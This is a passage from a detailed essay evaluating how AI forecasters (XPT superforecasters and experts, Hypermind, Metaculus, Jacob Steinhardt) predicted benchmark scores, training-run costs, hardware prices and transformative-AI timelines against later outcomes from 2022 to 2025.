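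Forecasters on this side also noted that others were moving their dates earlier. One team observed that Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years closer within months. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive, had also moved her estimate closer. These changes are evidence that earlier forecasts had been too late. They aren't independent evidence about the future, though, because Cotra and the Metaculus users were reacting to the same new models as the XPT teams.

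The most common argument for late dates was that AI predictions had been too optimistic for about 75 years. Several teams cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil and said most of his predictions for 2019 had been too early. Another team, arguing for earlier dates, named Kurzweil among the experts worth deferring to because he had spent so long on the subject.

This history is relevant to forecasts of AGI, but much less so to forecasts of test scores. The failed predictions were mostly about machines matching human abilities in general, so they don't show that people overestimate next year's result on a mathematics test. One team also cited an analysis of settled Metaculus questions to argue that the site's users were too optimistic about technology. This appears to be the early analysis that had made Lifland cautious, and Prieto's later results contradict it for benchmark scores.

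Other arguments for late dates concerned the technology itself. Several forecasters thought deep learning, the method behind all the recent systems, had limits that more computing power could not overcome. One team pointed out that earlier methods had also improved quickly before they stalled. Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and the early data don't show when it will level off. This uncertainty justifies wide ranges but not a low median, because growth could also continue for longer than expected.

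The definition of advanced AI gave forecasters another reason for caution, because a system had to meet all four criteria. One team doubted that any developer would aim for exactly that combination. By the time an AI could hold a two-hour conversation as a human would, nobody might care whether it could learn Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasters who reasoned this way could have predicted a late date for advanced AI while expecting rapid progress on each of the four abilities, so their dates may make them look more sceptical about AI than they were.

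The teams also considered outside events that might slow AI progress, such as war, legislation or attacks on AI systems, though they noted that war could also speed it up by starting an arms race. Some forecasters put the long-run chance of human extinction above 5%, and thought advanced AI might therefore never arrive. This may help explain why the superforecasters' range for advanced AI extended to 2120.

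One team that expected slow progress warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". It reasoned that more computing power and data probably couldn't remove every obstacle, but that AGI could arrive this century even if some remained.

### Peter McCluskey's account

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, later described the tournament on the forum LessWrong, in an account that *The extinction tournament* quotes at length. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The experts seemed to him more competent than journalists or politicians, but perhaps not by much.

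McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so his impression isn't enough to judge how good the experts were. The institute's records list 32 AI specialists, but only five or nine of them answered the questions on general AI, so a superforecaster could easily have gone through the tournament without debating the subject with a specialist.

McCluskey also thought the organisers had spread the discussion across too many questions. He counted 59 (the institute presumably reached its total of 172 by counting each deadline separately), and the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15, preferably more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

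By McCluskey's account, many superforecasters suspected that the recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the person had other objections that never came up.

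McCluskey accepts part of the blame. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he nearly forgot intelligent people might think the recent advances were mostly hype, and he hadn't prepared a case against that view. He wanted to show what share of human thinking the most general AI systems could already replace. His impression was that it had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, but he had no solid evidence for those figures. Without it, a sceptical superforecaster had little reason to trust his impression over the long record of failed predictions.

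McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. The institute's analysis partly supports him. It found that the superforecasters' views on AGI mattered, but that their lower estimates of AI risk did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to stall. McCluskey also noticed that the groups had given nearly the same forecasts for the 2030 test scores. He concluded that much of the dispute was about whether a high score is a sign of general intelligence or only of training for a narrow task.

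## 2022 to 2025: forecasts of training compute and cost against what was built

The XPT's participants underestimated money and hardware as well as test scores. This suggests that their forecasts of test scores were not too low only because the tests were poor measures of ability, since the cost of a training run or the price of a chip is less open to dispute than what a test score shows.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* covers three of the questions. In the first, participants forecast how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In the second, they forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of hardware that performs a billion arithmetic operations a second. The third concerned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Participants forecast how many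 times less computation a newer system would need by 2024 and 2030 to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 system, than AlexNet itself had needed.

For each question, 31 or 32 superforecasters gave answers, but only five to seven AI specialists did. Hadshar therefore used the answers of all 14 to 21 experts, about a third of whom worked in fields such as biology or nuclear weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 summary of resolved questions gives results for the four AI tests but not for these three questions, so the outcomes below are outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size and cost of AI models.

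### Two ways to cost a training run

Companies rarely publish what they paid for a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. One method is to count only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, an online essay, estimates that the cluster of linked chips behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $500 million and had the computing power of about 10,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips. If the run took 90 days and the chips last four years, it would use up about 6% of their life, or about $31 million of the cluster's cost.

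The other way to estimate the cost of a training run is to use the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. Renting 10,000 chips for 90 days at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $65 million. This estimate is usually higher because the rental price also covers the cloud company's other costs and its profit. Ajeya Cotra used rental prices in her report on AI timelines, and later noted that big companies pay two to three times less. Two estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two to three without either being wrong, and both are far below the price of the whole cluster.

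### The forecasts for 2024

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million (range $10–70 million) | $60 million | $43–50 million (GPT-4, 2022); $178 million by October 2024 |
| Operations per dollar in 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (range 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | – | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run, 2024–2050 | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% (extrapolated from earlier runs) |
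| Yearly gain in image-recognition efficiency, 2024–2030 | 23–58% | 41–70% | About 150% (historical rate) |

The forecasters' ranges run from the group's 5th percentile to its 95th, or use growth rates that follow from those percentiles.

The superforecasters' median of $35 million was probably already too low when they gave it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two months before the XPT closed, and *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) cites Epoch's estimates of $43 million and $50 million for that run. The forecast was for the largest run up to 2024, so if either estimate is correct, $35 million could not have been right.

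The XPT participants could hardly have known what GPT-4 cost, because OpenAI did not release it until March 2023 and the teams discussed the costs of published systems. One team put GPT-3 at $4.6 million, and another thought the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million. Compared with those figures, $35 million was a forecast of fairly fast growth over two years. GPT-4's cost was also within the superforecasters' range, so in 2022 they lacked information but had not yet made a large error.

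The superforecasters' error grew over the next two years. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* covers the highest cost in each of several years, and by October 2024 one year had resolved at $178 million. That is five times the superforecasters' median and two and a half times their 95th percentile, with some of the XPT's forecasting period still to run. If $178 million is a rental price, dividing it by three to allow for the largest discount that Cotra mentions gives about $59 million. This is still well above the superforecasters' median, but it is inside their range and almost equal to the experts' median.

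### What the growth rates imply for 2030

The difference between 11% and 34% a year seems modest until it compounds. Starting from $35 million in 2024, the ends of the two ranges give these costs for the largest run in 2030:

| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | Superforecasters, low end | $51 million |
| 11% | Superforecasters, high end | $65 million |
| 34% | Epoch, low end | $200 million |
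| 91.4% | Epoch, high end | $1.7 billion |

The first two rows understate what the superforecasters expected for 2030, because Hadshar calculated the growth rates from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050. Their direct forecast for 2030 was a median of about $100 million and a 95th percentile of $250 million. The median implies growth of about 19% a year up to 2030. Their median for 2050 works out at about $300 million, which implies growth of less than 6% a year from 2030 to 2050.

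The $178 million run had already passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2030. At Epoch's lowest growth rate, costs would rise from $178 million to $300 million in less than two years. Even if the run cost only $59 million, costs would reach $300 million in about six years at that rate, two decades earlier than the superforecasters expected.

Epoch's range may itself be too cautious. Ben Cottier, whose work for Epoch is the source of the range, also estimated that the cost of final training runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. Starting from GPT-4's $43 million, that rate gives about $130 million in 2023 and $410 million in 2024.

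None of the three questions covered the number of operations in the largest run, but we can estimate it. The superforecasters' hardware forecasts imply that a dollar would buy about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2030, so a $100 million run would use about 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times larger, will likely be feasible by then. Epoch based this on what power, chips and data would allow. Companies may choose not to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run would require.

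The experts' first forecasts for 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters'. After the team discussions, the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. On this question, the debate seems to have moved the better-informed group in the wrong direction.

### Why forecasters expected spending to level off

The low forecasts mostly came from people who multiplied the cost of a recent training run by a modest factor. The high forecasters started from what a company could afford, or from the share of national income that governments had spent on projects such as the Manhattan Project, and assumed spending would rise quickly towards that level. The teams' written summaries give several reasons for preferring the first approach.

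The claim that costs had been stable at around $10 million was already out of date, as GPT-4 shows. It also relied on very few observations. Only a handful of companies could make runs of this size, so two or three years without a much larger published run was weak evidence of what those companies were preparing. Cotra had pointed out that developers finish a run some time before they publish it, and she guessed that the largest unpublished run was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. The question covered unpublished runs too, but Hadshar found no sign that the XPT forecasters had allowed for them.

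Some teams thought a shortage of text would keep runs small. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggested that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data to train on properly, and one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. But the number of parameters isn't a good guide to cost, because the computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind trained it on over four times as much text, so the two runs needed about the same computation. A developer who followed Chinchilla's example would spend as much on a smaller model. The shortage of text may still limit runs, but it didn't stop costs from rising between 2022 and 2024.

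The teams also argued, partly correctly, that the recent growth was unsustainable. In 2018 OpenAI had estimated that the computation in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold each year. One XPT team calculated that at this pace a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's whole budget. In *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) also argued that such growth could not continue for long. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the computation of the 2012 system that made deep learning popular.

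Later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth each year, so those who doubted the 2018 trend of tenfold growth were correct. But the superforecasters expected spending to grow by less than a fifth each year up to 2030, which is far slower than fourfold growth. Doubts about the 2018 trend were a good reason to reject a figure of $200 billion for 2024, but they gave little support for one as low as $35 million.

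Spending on the largest training runs rose while the price of computation fell, because the lower price made it worthwhile to train larger models. Another argument had been that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size, so total spending would level off. That argument assumed developers wanted a certain amount of computation and would keep the savings when it got cheaper.

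One team noted that participants seemed to agree an experiment should not last more than a few months, which might cap what anyone could spend on it. But this holds only if the number of chips is also fixed. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* roughly estimates that the largest cluster grew from the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 to about 100,000 around 2024, at a cost of billions of dollars. With ten times as many chips, a company can spend ten times as much without training for any longer.

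Two suggestions about 2050 are still unresolved. One is that developers will build AI from many separately trained parts, so each experiment stays small while total spending grows. The other is that systems will learn continuously, so it will no longer make sense to speak of a single training run.

### Actual investment

In 2022 technology share prices had fallen, and one team wrote that "The days of 'easy money' may be over", pointing to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Some participants also suspected that companies had been spending on large models for status and would soon stop.

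The companies spent more instead. Digital Trends reported in 2024 that Microsoft had invested $20 billion in a single quarter, and that it was investing as much capital each quarter as it had in a whole year before 2020. Google's capital spending in the third quarter of 2024 was $13 billion, up 63%. Not all of that money went into AI, and data centres serve customers as well as training runs, so OpenAI's spending is a closer comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest single training run in 2050 was about $300 million, which is 0.6% of that $50 billion.

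The arguments that spending would be high were more accurate. Several teams had written that wealthy companies were competing to develop AI, and that spending would rise as the systems became more valuable. Both were true by 2024.

The XPT also included questions on US spending on computer research and development and on the share of US GDP from software and information services. These questions, which resolve in 2030, may capture only part of the increase in investment, because companies count the cost of building a data centre as capital spending rather than research.

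### Chip prices and training efficiency

The hardware forecasts failed for the simpler reason that they started from bad data. To compare them with Cotra's, Hadshar converted the price of processing speed into operations per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷. Epoch's estimate in 2023 was already six times higher, and nearly three times the optimistic end of their range.

One team traced the error to an out-of-date Wikipedia article on graphics chip prices, which was linked in the question's description. Many forecasters took their baseline from the article and so predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Five of the team's eight forecasters had used the faulty data. The team concluded that its own forecast was faulty "for all dates and percentiles", but the group's final median was still far too low.

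Part of the gap comes from the wording of the XPT question, which asked for a chip's retail price when it first goes on sale. Large companies pay less, and Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference between the superforecasters' forecast and Cotra's, which was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for 2025.

Cotra had also made a large mistake about prices at the time. Her 2020 forecast for 2025 was about 4 × 10¹⁷, lower than the superforecasters', and in 2022 she raised it almost tenfold. She had based it on a chip that was about to become obsolete, and its successor was two to three times better value. She had also used rental prices, which were two to three times what big companies paid, and assumed that developers used a third of a chip's theoretical speed when they had learned to use about half. The three corrections, none of which depended on predicting anything after 2022, multiply to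 a factor of between 6 and 13.5.

The superforecasters were also more cautious than Cotra about long-run prices. Their median forecasts imply that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, compared with every 2.5 years in her model. She gave more weight to new technologies such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electrical signals. The XPT teams mentioned these too, but also listed physical limits, rare materials and a possible war over Taiwan, where companies make many of the most advanced chips. Nobody can settle this disagreement yet. Cotra herself considered her price forecasts the least reliable numbers in her report, especially after 2040.

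Training efficiency was the one measure on which the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra. In a 2020 study for OpenAI, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 the best system needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The superforecasters' median implies a slightly slower pace between 2024 and 2030, with the requirement halving every 19 months. In Cotra's model, the computation needed for a far more general system halves only every two to three and a half years, because she thought a general ability would be harder to improve than a score on a fixed test.

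In December 2022, after the XPT had closed, Epoch estimated that the compute needed to train image-recognition models to a given level of performance had been halving about every nine months. From 2024 to 2030, halving every 19 months would make training about 13 times more efficient, and halving every nine months would make it about 250 times more efficient. Hadshar's article on the Direct Approach gives Epoch's range of yearly improvement as a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 in one table and 2.2 to 5.6 in another. The superforecasters' highest rate is below both ranges, but the experts' highest rate, a factor of 1.7, is just inside the first.

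It is unclear whether anyone will properly settle the ImageNet question. One team found that nobody had submitted an entry to the public leaderboard OpenAI set up to track these efficiency gains. Researchers had moved on to building larger models, and few had a reason to keep reducing the compute needed to match a system from 2012. Some teams therefore expected efficiency on this measure to stop improving. They may have been right about the leaderboard, even though AI training in general kept getting more efficient.

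### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020 Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, nearly 30 times the superforecasters' median for 2024. She also thought it quite likely that there would be a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. The estimated costs of GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in August 2022 are well below these figures, so her early milestones were too high unless companies kept much larger runs secret. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she said that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

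Costs then rose towards her figure. In October 2024, when Metaculus had resolved one year at $178 million, its users' median forecasts for the next two dates it asked about were $379 million and $873 million. Projecting GPT-4's $43 million cost forward to 2025 gives $100 million to $300 million using Epoch's range, and about $1.3 billion if costs kept tripling each year as they had historically. Brockman's testimony implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, so it could have afforded a billion-dollar training run, but this doesn't show that it made one.

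Cotra's forecast was either too high by a factor of a few or close to correct. The superforecasters made their forecast two years after hers, for a date one year before her target date, and it was too low by a factor of about five.

### What the forecasts do to timeline models

Hadshar put the XPT forecasts into two models that estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Both models start with the computation needed to train such a system, then calculate when a developer will be able to afford it, given how fast spending grows, how fast computation gets cheaper and how much improved algorithms reduce the amount needed.

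Cotra's "biological anchors" model bases its estimates of the computation needed on four biological quantities: the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain does over a lifetime, the computation animals' brains did over the course of evolution, and the amount of information in the human genome. The resulting estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and Cotra combined them into one wide distribution.

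Forecasts of when transformative AI will be affordable depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. In a simplified example, transformative AI needs 100,000 times more computation than anyone can afford today, which is about 16.6 doublings, and algorithms do not improve. In Cotra's model, spending and the amount of computation a dollar buys each double every 2.5 years, so affordable computation doubles every 1.25 years and closes the gap in 21 years. With the superforecasters' doubling times of 8.4 years for spending and 4.1 years for computation per dollar, affordable computation doubles about every 2.8 years and closes the gap in 46 years.

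The full model behaves in a similar way. Hadshar ran it with Cotra's inputs and then with the superforecasters':

| Inputs | Enough computation affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, fastest progress | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
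| Superforecasters, slowest progress | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The forecast of spending growth accounted for more of the change than any other input. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, about 50 years earlier than the date from the superforecasters' inputs.

Epoch's Direct Approach model, from May 2023, estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. With Epoch's default inputs, the median date for transformative AI is 2036, and the probability that it arrives by 2050 is 70%. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' inputs give 2065 and 38%, and the experts' inputs give 2052 and 49%.

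These dates come from the two models, using the superforecasters' inputs. With those inputs, the models put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at about 35% and 53%, while the superforecasters gave 3.75% in the XPT's final survey. They evidently doubted the models, or at least the assumption that enough computation is sufficient for transformative AI. The results also depend heavily on how much computation is assumed to be necessary. If the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very soon even with the slow growth the superforecasters predicted.

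Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's model using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch's measurements with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had published an updated version of her model. Cotra and Davidson had been close on both spending and the price of computation. Their large mistake was about algorithms, which they expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's measurements put the gain at about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study, which measured efficiency at matching AlexNet, by then an easy task. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. The XPT's efficiency question also used AlexNet, so a forecaster who answered it perfectly would still have underestimated progress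 on the most advanced systems.

Epoch's estimates imply that effective computation, the computation in the largest training run adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6. Multiplying the superforecasters' median rates for spending, prices and ImageNet efficiency gives a factor of about 2 a year.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030. Davidson's model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, so the result is not strictly comparable with Hadshar's 2090. The 2030 forecast also depends on growth continuing at a rate that companies can sustain only by investing far more each year.

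## 2023 to 2025: the later rounds of the MATH and MMLU contest

The second deadline in Steinhardt's contest was 30 June 2023. By then the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues had trained further for their paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 itself. Both records had risen by about 19 points in a year. GPT-4 was close to expert level on MMLU, which the blog Planned Obsolescence puts at 89.8%, the score of someone at the 95th percentile of human test takers in every subject.

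In 2021, the Hypermind crowd expected 21% on MATH by this date. After Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, forecasters on Hypermind and Metaculus made new predictions for 2023, and Steinhardt published his own on 17 July 2022. The table gives the central forecasts as they stood that day. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast in July 2022 | MATH | Error in points | MMLU | Error in points |
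|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | −4.4 | about 83% | about +3 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| No-change forecast | 50.3% | +19.3 | 67.5% | +18.9 |

The Hypermind crowd expected MMLU to rise by 5 points, about a quarter of the actual gain. *AI forecasting two years in* describes the result as far outside the crowd's predicted range. The crowd's MATH forecast was much better. Steinhardt thought it beat his own because it was narrower and still contained the result, which means it gave that result more probability.

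Steinhardt gave a 33% chance to a MATH score of 66% or less and a 50% chance to 73% or less, which puts the actual score of 69.6% at his 41st percentile. The MMLU result was at his 66th. Both are near the middle of his forecasts, but he acknowledges that two results can't show that someone is well calibrated.

Metaculus users' forecasts for MATH got slightly worse as the deadline approached. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the final median was 76.3% and the lower quartile was 70.7%, so the result fell below the middle half of their forecast. On MMLU, the final median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly right. But users had probably seen GPT-4's published score by then, so the July 2022 forecasts are the fairer test of foresight.

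### How Steinhardt built his forecast

Steinhardt and his research group spent one hour on the forecasts. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first guesses, discussed them and then revised them. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes several ways to estimate the MATH score.

One was trend extrapolation. He calculated that the record had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would take it to 85.1% by June 2023. Scores on other language benchmarks had often jumped and then slowed, so he assumed 60% of that pace and got 71%.

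He also estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress that year. He put the chance of no record-setting language model at 18% and the chance of no major paper on mathematics at 33%. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. He went higher because he thought they would tend to happen together, and that developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

The most detailed estimate added up possible improvements to Minerva, the largest of which was a better way to choose among its answers. When the 62-billion-parameter Minerva tried each problem 256 times, it found a correct solution at least once on 68% or more of the problems, but majority voting picked the right answer on only 43.4%. Choosing perfectly would have added about 25 points with the same model. Assuming a large company made a serious attempt, the estimate's median total gain was 21 points, with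 a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28.

Combining these estimates gave a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. His original 71% was closer to the result, and the adjustment meant his forecast was not independent of the Metaculus crowd's.

A year later he went through his list of improvements and guessed how much each had contributed:

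| Source of improvement on MATH | Points expected in July 2022 | Points credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among answers than majority voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 4, but probably wouldn't happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
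| More general training text | Not considered | 2 |

The 8 points for reasoning come from training that Lightman and colleagues meant only to change the format of GPT-4's solutions. They had the model write solutions to MATH training problems and trained it on the ones with correct final answers, so that it would put each step on its own line. Steinhardt suspects that this also made the model more accurate. Huang and colleagues had used a similar method in 2022 to raise a score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 74% to 82%.

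He had estimated the benefit of a bigger model while holding the amount of training text constant, forgetting that developers usually train bigger models on more text. He had also assumed that a new system would be at least as good as Minerva in every respect, but Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, though they said their text was better filtered.

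The zero in the table depends on the contest's rules. Lightman and colleagues found a better way to choose among answers, which added about 10 points, but they trained it on data that the rules excluded. If the higher score had counted, it would have been close to 80%, at about the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and both he and the Metaculus crowd would have been too low on MATH. Some Metaculus users may have expected it to count, which would explain their high final median.

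Steinhardt calls his reasoning "good but not great". The evidence that his reasons were right is weaker than the evidence that his forecast was. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, so his figures for those rows are guesses, and the figure for reasoning comes from a different test. His numbers also add up to 18 points, but the score rose by 19.3.

For MMLU he started from a hypothetical model that matched Minerva on the 19 science and mathematics subjects and Chinchilla, the record holder, on the other 38. Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 subjects and Chinchilla scored 54.9%, so the hypothetical model would gain 20.1 points over Chinchilla on a third of the 57 subjects, or 6.7 points overall, and would score 74.2%. He estimated that MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month and assumed they would continue at 75% of that pace, which added 10.8 points and gave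 85%. A second estimate, which added up likely improvements, gave 79.2%, and his final median of 82% was between the two.

He expected the gains to come from general progress in language models, and they did. OpenAI got 86.4% by showing GPT-4 five example questions before each new one, without training it for MMLU, having it write out its reasoning or letting it search for information. But his method was less reliable than the result suggests. If he had started from Chinchilla's reported 67.5%, the same slowed trend would have given only 78.3%. Without the slowdown, 1.2 points a month over the 15 months from Chinchilla's publication to the deadline gives 85.5%, less than a point below the result. Extrapolating the trend without a slowdown therefore came close on MMLU but missed by more than 15 points on MATH. The MMLU trend also ranged from about 0.8 to 2.5 points a month depending on the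 starting date.

### Why the Hypermind crowd did worse

Hypermind's forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt had written publicly that its 72.5% median for MMLU seemed too low. He thought a developer could reach 74.2% by combining what was already known. Hypermind's forecasters could have used his argument, and the extra month gave them more information than he or the Metaculus users had in July.

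Someone who had taken part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT suggested several explanations in a comment on Steinhardt's article. One was that Hypermind's traders were less informed. Another was that the site displayed the current record next to each question, which might have drawn poorly informed forecasters towards it. No one tested this, and the Metaculus question is evidence that it isn't the full explanation. Metaculus users forecast about 83%, even though the question's background also gave the 67.5% record. However, the same sentence included a warning that the 2022 result had been well outside the earlier forecasters' intervals, which may have offset any pull from the current record.

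The commenter also asked whether Hypermind's 2023 numbers included 2021 forecasts that nobody had updated. Old forecasts can't have dominated the MATH median, which moved from 21% to 64.1%. They could have lowered the MMLU median, where the original forecasts were closer to the new ones and outdated ones would be harder to notice.

The commenter was the participant who skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score early, but such abstentions probably explain little of Hypermind's miss. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the month Hypermind stopped taking forecasts, so few people could have known its score in time. A few better-informed people would barely have moved the median of dozens of forecasts. Inside knowledge could have mattered somewhat more in the XPT, which accepted forecasts until the end of October.

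### Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly equal at the top, with Metaculus slightly ahead. The XPT's AI experts came next, then its superforecasters, and the Hypermind crowd came last.

He was not a neutral judge, because he had commissioned the contest, was ranking his own forecast, and had the final say on ambiguous MATH results. In 2022 he had said it was "a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve a forecast, though he expected most cases to be clear. His median forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's had nearly the same total error across the two tests, so the medians don't show who forecast better.

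Ranking the XPT groups was harder because the XPT had no questions about 2023. Steinhardt used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for the following year as a proxy, reasoning that Metaculus users had an extra year of information and had done well in the previous round. By that forecast, the chance of a result above the superforecasters' 95th percentile was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the AI experts, the chances were about 15% and 30%.

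For a perfectly calibrated group, the probability should be 5% at the time of the forecast. Later news will move it up or down, but its possible later values must still average 5%, so it can reach 25% in at most a fifth of cases and 50% in at most a tenth. The experts' 15% and 30% could occur in up to a third and a sixth of cases. So the proxy, which mainly measured how surprising the year's news had been, is evidence that the superforecasters were too low, but not strong evidence, especially as GPT-4's release affected both tests.

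The outcomes support Steinhardt's ranking of the two XPT groups. On average, the superforecasters had given the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY a probability of about 12%, and the AI experts about 30%. These figures are the Forecasting Research Institute's four-test averages with the Olympiad removed.

The proxy was itself too low compared with the record at the end of 2024. In August 2023 the Metaculus median forecast for MATH on 30 June 2024 was 88.9%, and Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% for the best score before 2025. That record is above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and just below the experts' 95th percentile of 95%. But OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% only in September 2024, so the June record was probably lower, and the proxy and both groups' forecasts would look better against it.

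Steinhardt had believed in 2022 that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind crowd did, so he was surprised that the experts did well. He suggested that researchers who agree to register forecasts may be better at it than their colleagues. Researchers may also try harder when asked for exact numbers and paid a little for accuracy, as in the XPT, than in the hallway conversations that had shaped his earlier impression. He became more optimistic that experts could forecast well with some training and the right incentives.

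A survey that AI Impacts ran in mid-2022 supports the first explanation, though it can't rule out the second. According to Planned Obsolescence, the machine-learning researchers surveyed expected it to take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class or answer simple factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The survey covered a much broader group of researchers than the XPT, and its questions were about practical tasks, so the XPT experts' forecasts of test scores may not represent the field's expectations.

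### What happened to the 2024 and 2025 rounds

Steinhardt ended his 2023 article by looking forward to the next round of results, but neither he nor Hypermind appears to have published scores for the last two rounds. Metaculus closed its version of the MATH question on 29 June 2025 and planned to resolve it by 29 August, but still listed it as unresolved in October.

We can still put limits on the MATH errors, because a record can't fall. The best score in June 2025 was at least the 94.8% from the end of 2024, and the best score in June 2024 was somewhere between 69.6% and 94.8%. The table compares these limits with the crowd forecasts from the two platforms:

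| Deadline | Best MATH score | Hypermind forecast from 2021 | Error in points | Metaculus forecast from July 2022 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 50.3% | 12.7% | +37.6 | – | – |
| June 2023 | 69.6% | 21% | +48.6 | 74% | −4.4 |
| June 2024 | 69.6–94.8% | 31% | +38.6 to +63.8 | 83% | −13.4 to +11.8 |
| June 2025 | At least 94.8% | 52% | At least +42.8 | 88% | At least +6.8 |

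In 2021 the crowd expected MATH scores to grow steadily from 6.9%, and the later scores stayed about 40 points or more above that path. When Hypermind's forecasters made new forecasts a year later, their error for the coming year fell from 37.6 points to 5.5 on MATH but grew from 10.4 points to 13.9 on MMLU.

The Metaculus crowd's 2022 forecast was slightly too high for 2023, too low for 2025, and possibly too low for 2024. By August 2023, researchers had reported a score of 84.3% for GPT-4 with the ability to run code, above the 83% forecast for June 2024, but people disagreed about whether a score with such a tool should count.

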